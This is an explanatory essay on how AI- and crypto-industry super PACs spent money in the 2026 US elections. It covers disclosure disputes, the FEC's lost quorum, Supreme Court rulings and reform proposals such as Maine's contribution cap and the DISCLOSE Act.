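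It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. Transformer describes an ad in which Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under the tax rules. Nobody outside the group knows whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

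Jobs and Democracy eventually spent more than $13 million on Alex Bores alone, so Transformer was wrong to conclude in April that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. Transformer's point about appearances was better, because politicians had reason to think for two months that one of the world's richest AI companies was ready to pay for ads. That belief helps a group that relies on deterrence, whether or not it is true.

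The secrecy is awkward for Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Its rival, Leading the Future, named the donors to its super PACs, but also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors are secret. Cohen told Transformer that Public First Action's arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true but a weak defence. A better defence is that an OpenAI employee who gave to Public First Action was opposing a group that OpenAI's president had funded, and could reasonably want to keep the donation private. That argument is much weaker for anyone who gave millions.

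### Who Leading the Future paid

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's two arms, Think Big and American Mission, were hiding whom they paid. According to the Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had sent 96.8 per cent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4 per cent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

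Both companies are registered in Delaware. They were formed on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center says they seem to exist only on paper.

A committee must report the name of each company it pays and what the payment was for. If it hires a genuine advertising firm, it generally doesn't have to list the camera crews and printers that the firm hires. But it may not set up or use a shell company to hide the real suppliers from its reports. The complaint depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real businesses that deal with the super PACs at arm's length. The Campaign Legal Center argues that two unknown new companies could hardly have supplied such a wide range of services themselves. It has circumstantial evidence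 for this but has not identified any hidden suppliers.

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with the law, according to Birnbaum, the article's author. They did not change the practice after the complaint. On 10 June, American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge $220,617 for text messages, production and ad placement in Oklahoma's Senate race, and it was still paying the company in July for messaging in Wyoming. On 21 August, Think Big reported paying Lantern $251,756 for a House race in Massachusetts. These amounts come from single reports and are not totals.

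Naming production firms would help people check whether a super PAC is really independent, though most voters would learn little from the names. A super PAC can break the coordination rules by using a consultant who has recently worked for the candidate and passes on inside information. If the reports name only Lantern, nobody can search them for a firm that worked for both the candidate and the super PAC. The Campaign Legal Center suggests more ordinary motives for secrecy. Political firms usually serve one party, and some may not have wanted their clients to know they were working for a network that helps both parties or opposes AI regulation.

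The FEC couldn't have acted on the complaint by early December, and there was no public sign that it had. The lack of a public sign wouldn't be enough to show that it hadn't acted, because the commission keeps its enforcement cases confidential until it closes them.

### A regulator that could not act

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty or issue an advisory opinion. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner and Republican commissioners resigned. From October 2025 it had only two members, both Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported in October that the commission still could not enforce the law. Every super PAC ad of the 2026 primaries and general election ran while the commission lacked a quorum.

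Staff continued to publish reports and to write to committees about missing data, which is why figures on crypto and AI spending exist. But the commission built up a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of which are close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The complaint about Think Big and American Mission is not yet close to expiring, since the limit for payments made in early 2026 falls in early 2031.

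A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of 7 December and seemed likely to confirm them.

Their arrival would restore the quorum, but the FEC might still not enforce the rules. A case needs four votes to proceed, so with two Democrats and two Republicans, any one commissioner could stop it. The FEC often deadlocked along party lines even when it had all its members. It has also dismissed a similar complaint, about large payments that Trump's 2020 campaign sent through a small number of vendors, and Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued the commission over that dismissal.

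### Why the courts separate gifts from spending

A better regulator could enforce the disclosure rules, but it couldn't limit how much a super PAC spends. Such a limit would violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it since 1976.

The Court treats gifts to candidates and independent ads differently for two reasons. First, limits on ad spending restrict speech more directly. A donor who may give a candidate only $3,500 has still shown support and can say anything else in public, but someone who may spend only $3,500 on ads can reach very few people. Second, the Court thinks independent ads pose less risk of corruption, because an ad that nobody arranged with the candidate is less useful as a bribe.

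The Court also defines corruption narrowly. The government may act against the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it. It may not limit spending because donors get a friendlier hearing or because rich people can pay for more speech than others. So Kalla and Broockman's finding that donors get better access to officials doesn't help the case for limits in court.

Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports that the Court extended this reasoning to political parties on 30 June. In *NRSC v. FEC*, it ruled 6–3 that parties may spend unlimited amounts in coordination with their own candidates. The old limits ranged from $65,300 for most House races to nearly $32.4 million for the presidency, according to Ballotpedia.

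The Court had upheld those limits in 2001 to stop donors from getting around the limits on gifts to candidates. Without them, a donor who had given a candidate the maximum could give the party another $44,300, and the party could spend it as the candidate wished. In 2026 the majority decided that other rules deal with this risk well enough. According to the FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al*, the majority pointed to the limits on gifts to candidates, the rules on earmarked gifts, and disclosure. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces this reasoning to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the 2001 case. The 2026 dissenters warned of "untold harm" to the political system.

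The practical effect on crypto and AI groups is limited, because the rules for super PACs and the limits on contributions to parties did not change. But when Fairshake attacks a candidate, the candidate's party can now work with them on response ads and run as many as it can afford. That could matter in a Senate race, but it won't help much in primaries, where parties seldom take sides and where much of the AI money went.

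The ruling may matter more as a guide to future cases. The majority treated disclosure and limits on gifts to candidates as the proper tools against corruption, so those rules look fairly safe. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee, et al. v. Federal Election Commission, et al.* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh began from the principle that limits on spending "necessarily abridge" free speech. A Court that starts from that principle is unlikely to approve a cap on Fairshake's spending.

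### The arguments over limits

The case for limits rests mainly on how politicians behave. If three companies pay for a $10 million campaign that puts someone in the Senate, the new senator knows whom to thank, regardless of who designed the ads. The Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* argues that such sums leave candidates indebted to donors, and that super PACs have been involved in many corrupt deals over 15 years. In 2023, a jury in Ohio convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the state House, over about $60 million that an energy company's interests had paid to a nonprofit he secretly controlled. The case shows that money given to an outside group can work as a bribe, but it is weaker evidence about groups that are truly independent. Prosecutors also won it under existing bribery laws.

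Supporters of limits also argue that they would make political influence more equal. The Court rejects this argument, but many voters find it convincing. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million. If 5,000 people gave $100 each, they would raise $500,000, a fiftieth of that. A lawmaker who hears from both will know that only the Brockmans can pay for a month of attack ads in the next primary.

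Opponents of limits answer that people need money to reach an audience, and that letting the government cap spending on criticism of politicians would give politicians control over their critics. Bolster and von Spakovsky (2026) welcomed the June ruling as common sense for similar reasons in *First Amendment wins at Supreme Court to the horror of liberal justices*. The objection applies whichever side is speaking, since a spending cap that stopped Think Big from attacking Bores would also have stopped Jobs and Democracy from defending him.

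Limits can also protect incumbents, who start with name recognition, a staff and regular news coverage, while challengers have to buy attention. Research shows that ads have the most effect when voters know little about the candidates, so challengers have more to gain from them. A few rich backers can make an unknown candidate competitive within weeks, and one who had to rely on small donations might never get that far.

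The 2026 spending fits this defence poorly. In most of the contests they entered, crypto and AI groups backed candidates who were already likely to win, many of them incumbents. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep an appointed senator in office. There were exceptions, such as the safety groups' support for Bores, but the groups mostly used their freedom to reward people with power or to choose who would get it, and only rarely to help outsiders challenge them. This doesn't defeat the free speech argument, which would hold even if every dollar supported an incumbent.

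### Maine's cap

Maine's voters have tried to limit the donations that fund election ads rather than the ads themselves. In November 2024, nearly 75 per cent of them approved a law that bars anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local elections. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, PACs may not spend any part of a donation above that limit on such expenditures, and they must disclose how much each donor gave.

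The law was meant to challenge *SpeechNow*, the 2010 appeals court ruling that created super PACs. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether contributions to such groups can be limited. The Nation traces the idea to Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Lessig's side disputes the ruling's claim that gifts to a group can't corrupt if its spending is independent. A donor could offer a senator $1 million for a friendly super PAC in return for a vote. The gift would be a bribe even if the super PAC knew nothing about the deal and made its ads independently. Equal Citizens (2025), which defends the law alongside the state, points out that the Supreme Court has consistently accepted limits on contributions as a way to prevent such trades.

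I find no easy answer to that example in the *SpeechNow* reasoning.

 

The best reply is that bribery laws already cover the senator in the example, and that a cap would also restrict thousands of donors who have made no deal with anyone.

Two Maine PACs sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in July 2025, relying on *Citizens United* and the appeals court rulings that followed it. The case went to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine. In December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked that court to rule that the First Amendment forbids the cap. The Chamber still listed the case as pending in August 2026. One of its lawyers was Andrew G. Woodson, apparently the same Andrew Woodson whom Trump nominated to the FEC.

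Reformers disagree about whether pursuing the case is wise. If the First Circuit upheld the cap, its ruling would conflict with those of other appeals courts, and the Supreme Court would probably have to settle the matter. If the Supreme Court also upheld the cap, that could end super PACs in their present form. But the June ruling suggests that the Court is more likely to strike the cap down, which would turn a rule made by lower courts into a Supreme Court precedent.

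A federal version of Maine's cap would also do less than its supporters hope. It would limit gifts to a shared fund, but *Citizens United* would still let companies and individuals buy ads themselves. Three companies supplied more than 90 per cent of Fairshake's money for 2026, and each could afford its own ad campaign. Michael Bloomberg, the only funder of a $10 million super PAC in the Manhattan primary, could have paid for the ads directly. A cap would most restrict groups that pool large gifts from many people who can't each run an ad campaign.

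It might still change how the money is used. A company that bought its own ads would have to put its name on them. Viewers in Ohio would have seen that Coinbase was attacking Sherrod Brown, instead of seeing the name of a committee few people recognise. Some companies might have decided the ads weren't worth running.

### Montana and the powers of corporations

Campaigners in Montana have proposed to avoid the free speech question by having the state stop granting corporations the power to spend money on elections. Corporations exist only because state law creates them, and the state decides their powers. The campaigners argue that the plan would not ban any speech, because a corporation can't have a right to use a power it was never given. Companies from other states would face the same restriction when they operated in Montana.

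The plan could fail in court because the Supreme Court looks at what a law does as well as how its drafters describe it. The Court has long held that a state may not make a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional right, and judges could easily decide that the plan does this. In 2012, two years after *Citizens United*, the Court also struck down a simpler Montana law, a century-old ban on corporate election spending.

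If the plan survived in court and other states copied it, it would affect the crypto industry much more than the AI industry. Companies supplied nearly all of Fairshake's money. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals, as Amodei did to Public First, and a law about corporate powers would not stop them from doing so again.

### Earlier and fuller disclosure

Disclosure has the strongest legal support of the main proposals. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, and in June 2026 it relied on them as a reason to strike down other limits. The best-known bill is the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010. Recent versions would make super PACs and politically active nonprofits report within 24 hours of spending $10,000 on elections, and name everyone who had given them $10,000 or more. The bill would also make money traceable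 when it passes from one group to another. It failed in the Senate in September 2022 by a vote of 49 to 49, short of the 60 votes it needed.

Congress has not closed the gap since. On 7 December 2026 Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, was still asking Congress in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* to make political advertisers name their donors before election day. The group also wants online ads to follow the same rules as television ads.

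Such a law would probably have identified the large donors behind the $24.3 million in the Public First case before the primaries. It might not have covered Anthropic's gifts, because the bill exempts donors who bar a group from using their money for elections. It would have changed less for Leading the Future, whose main donors were already public.

The main objection is that disclosure can expose donors to harassment. The Supreme Court took this concern seriously in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights group NAACP to hand over its membership list, and again in 2021, when it struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose donors to the state. A high threshold answers much of the objection, since few people who can give $10,000 to a political group are as vulnerable as the NAACP's members were. Congress could also address pop-up committees with a much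 smaller change, requiring super PACs to list their recent donors in the same rapid reports that list their ads.

### Public money and private pledges

Public financing would give candidates more money of their own without limiting super PACs. The federal government offers it only to presidential candidates. A bill that passed the House in 2021 but died in the Senate would have matched small donations to congressional candidates at six to one. A House candidate who raised $1 million in eligible donations would have received another $6 million, not far short of the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Bores. Matching funds would have been little help against $64 million in Ohio.

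Governments can offer candidates a fixed grant if candidates are free to refuse it, but they can't give a candidate more whenever an outside group attacks. Arizona did so until 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled that the extra payments penalised the group for speaking. A fixed grant would most help little-known candidates in primaries, where a modest amount of advertising can have a large effect and where the AI networks spent most of their money.

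Candidates can also promise to refuse outside help, which requires no new law. In the best-known example, the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group ran an ad that helped one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity chosen by the other. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air because each ad would have cost their preferred candidate money.

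That agreement worked because both candidates signed it and both had something to lose. It would probably work less well against a single-issue network. Think Big only attacked Bores and didn't support any of his rivals, so it isn't clear which of them should have paid. A candidate who makes the promise alone gives up friendly ads and still faces hostile ones. That may still be worthwhile if voters dislike the donors enough, as Doug Fiefia seems to have judged when he campaigned against AI super PACs in Utah. But a super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to spend.
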